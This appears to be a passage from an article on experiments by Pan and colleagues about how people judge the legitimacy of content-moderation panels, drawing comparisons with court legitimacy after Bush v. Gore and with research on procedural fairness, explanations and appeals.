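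When the US Supreme Court settled the 2000 presidential election in Bush v. Gore, the losing side complied quickly, and research that Pan and colleagues cite found no measurable damage to the court's standing. The political scientist James Gibson, whose work both experiments draw on, attributes such results to a reserve of goodwill that lets people tolerate decisions they oppose. The court had built up that goodwill over a long time, whereas a new moderation panel would start with almost none. Both experiments measured only first impressions, so they can't show whether a panel would earn such goodwill over many decisions.

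Platforms can try to build goodwill whichever group decides. Pan and colleagues cite research on courts and policing that found people regard a process as fairer when authorities explain their decisions and let those affected state their case. Knowing they have this right can help even if they never use it. For a platform, this would mean giving reasons and an appeal both to people whose posts it removes and to people whose reports it rejects. But a good explanation can also make users more willing to accept an unfair rule.
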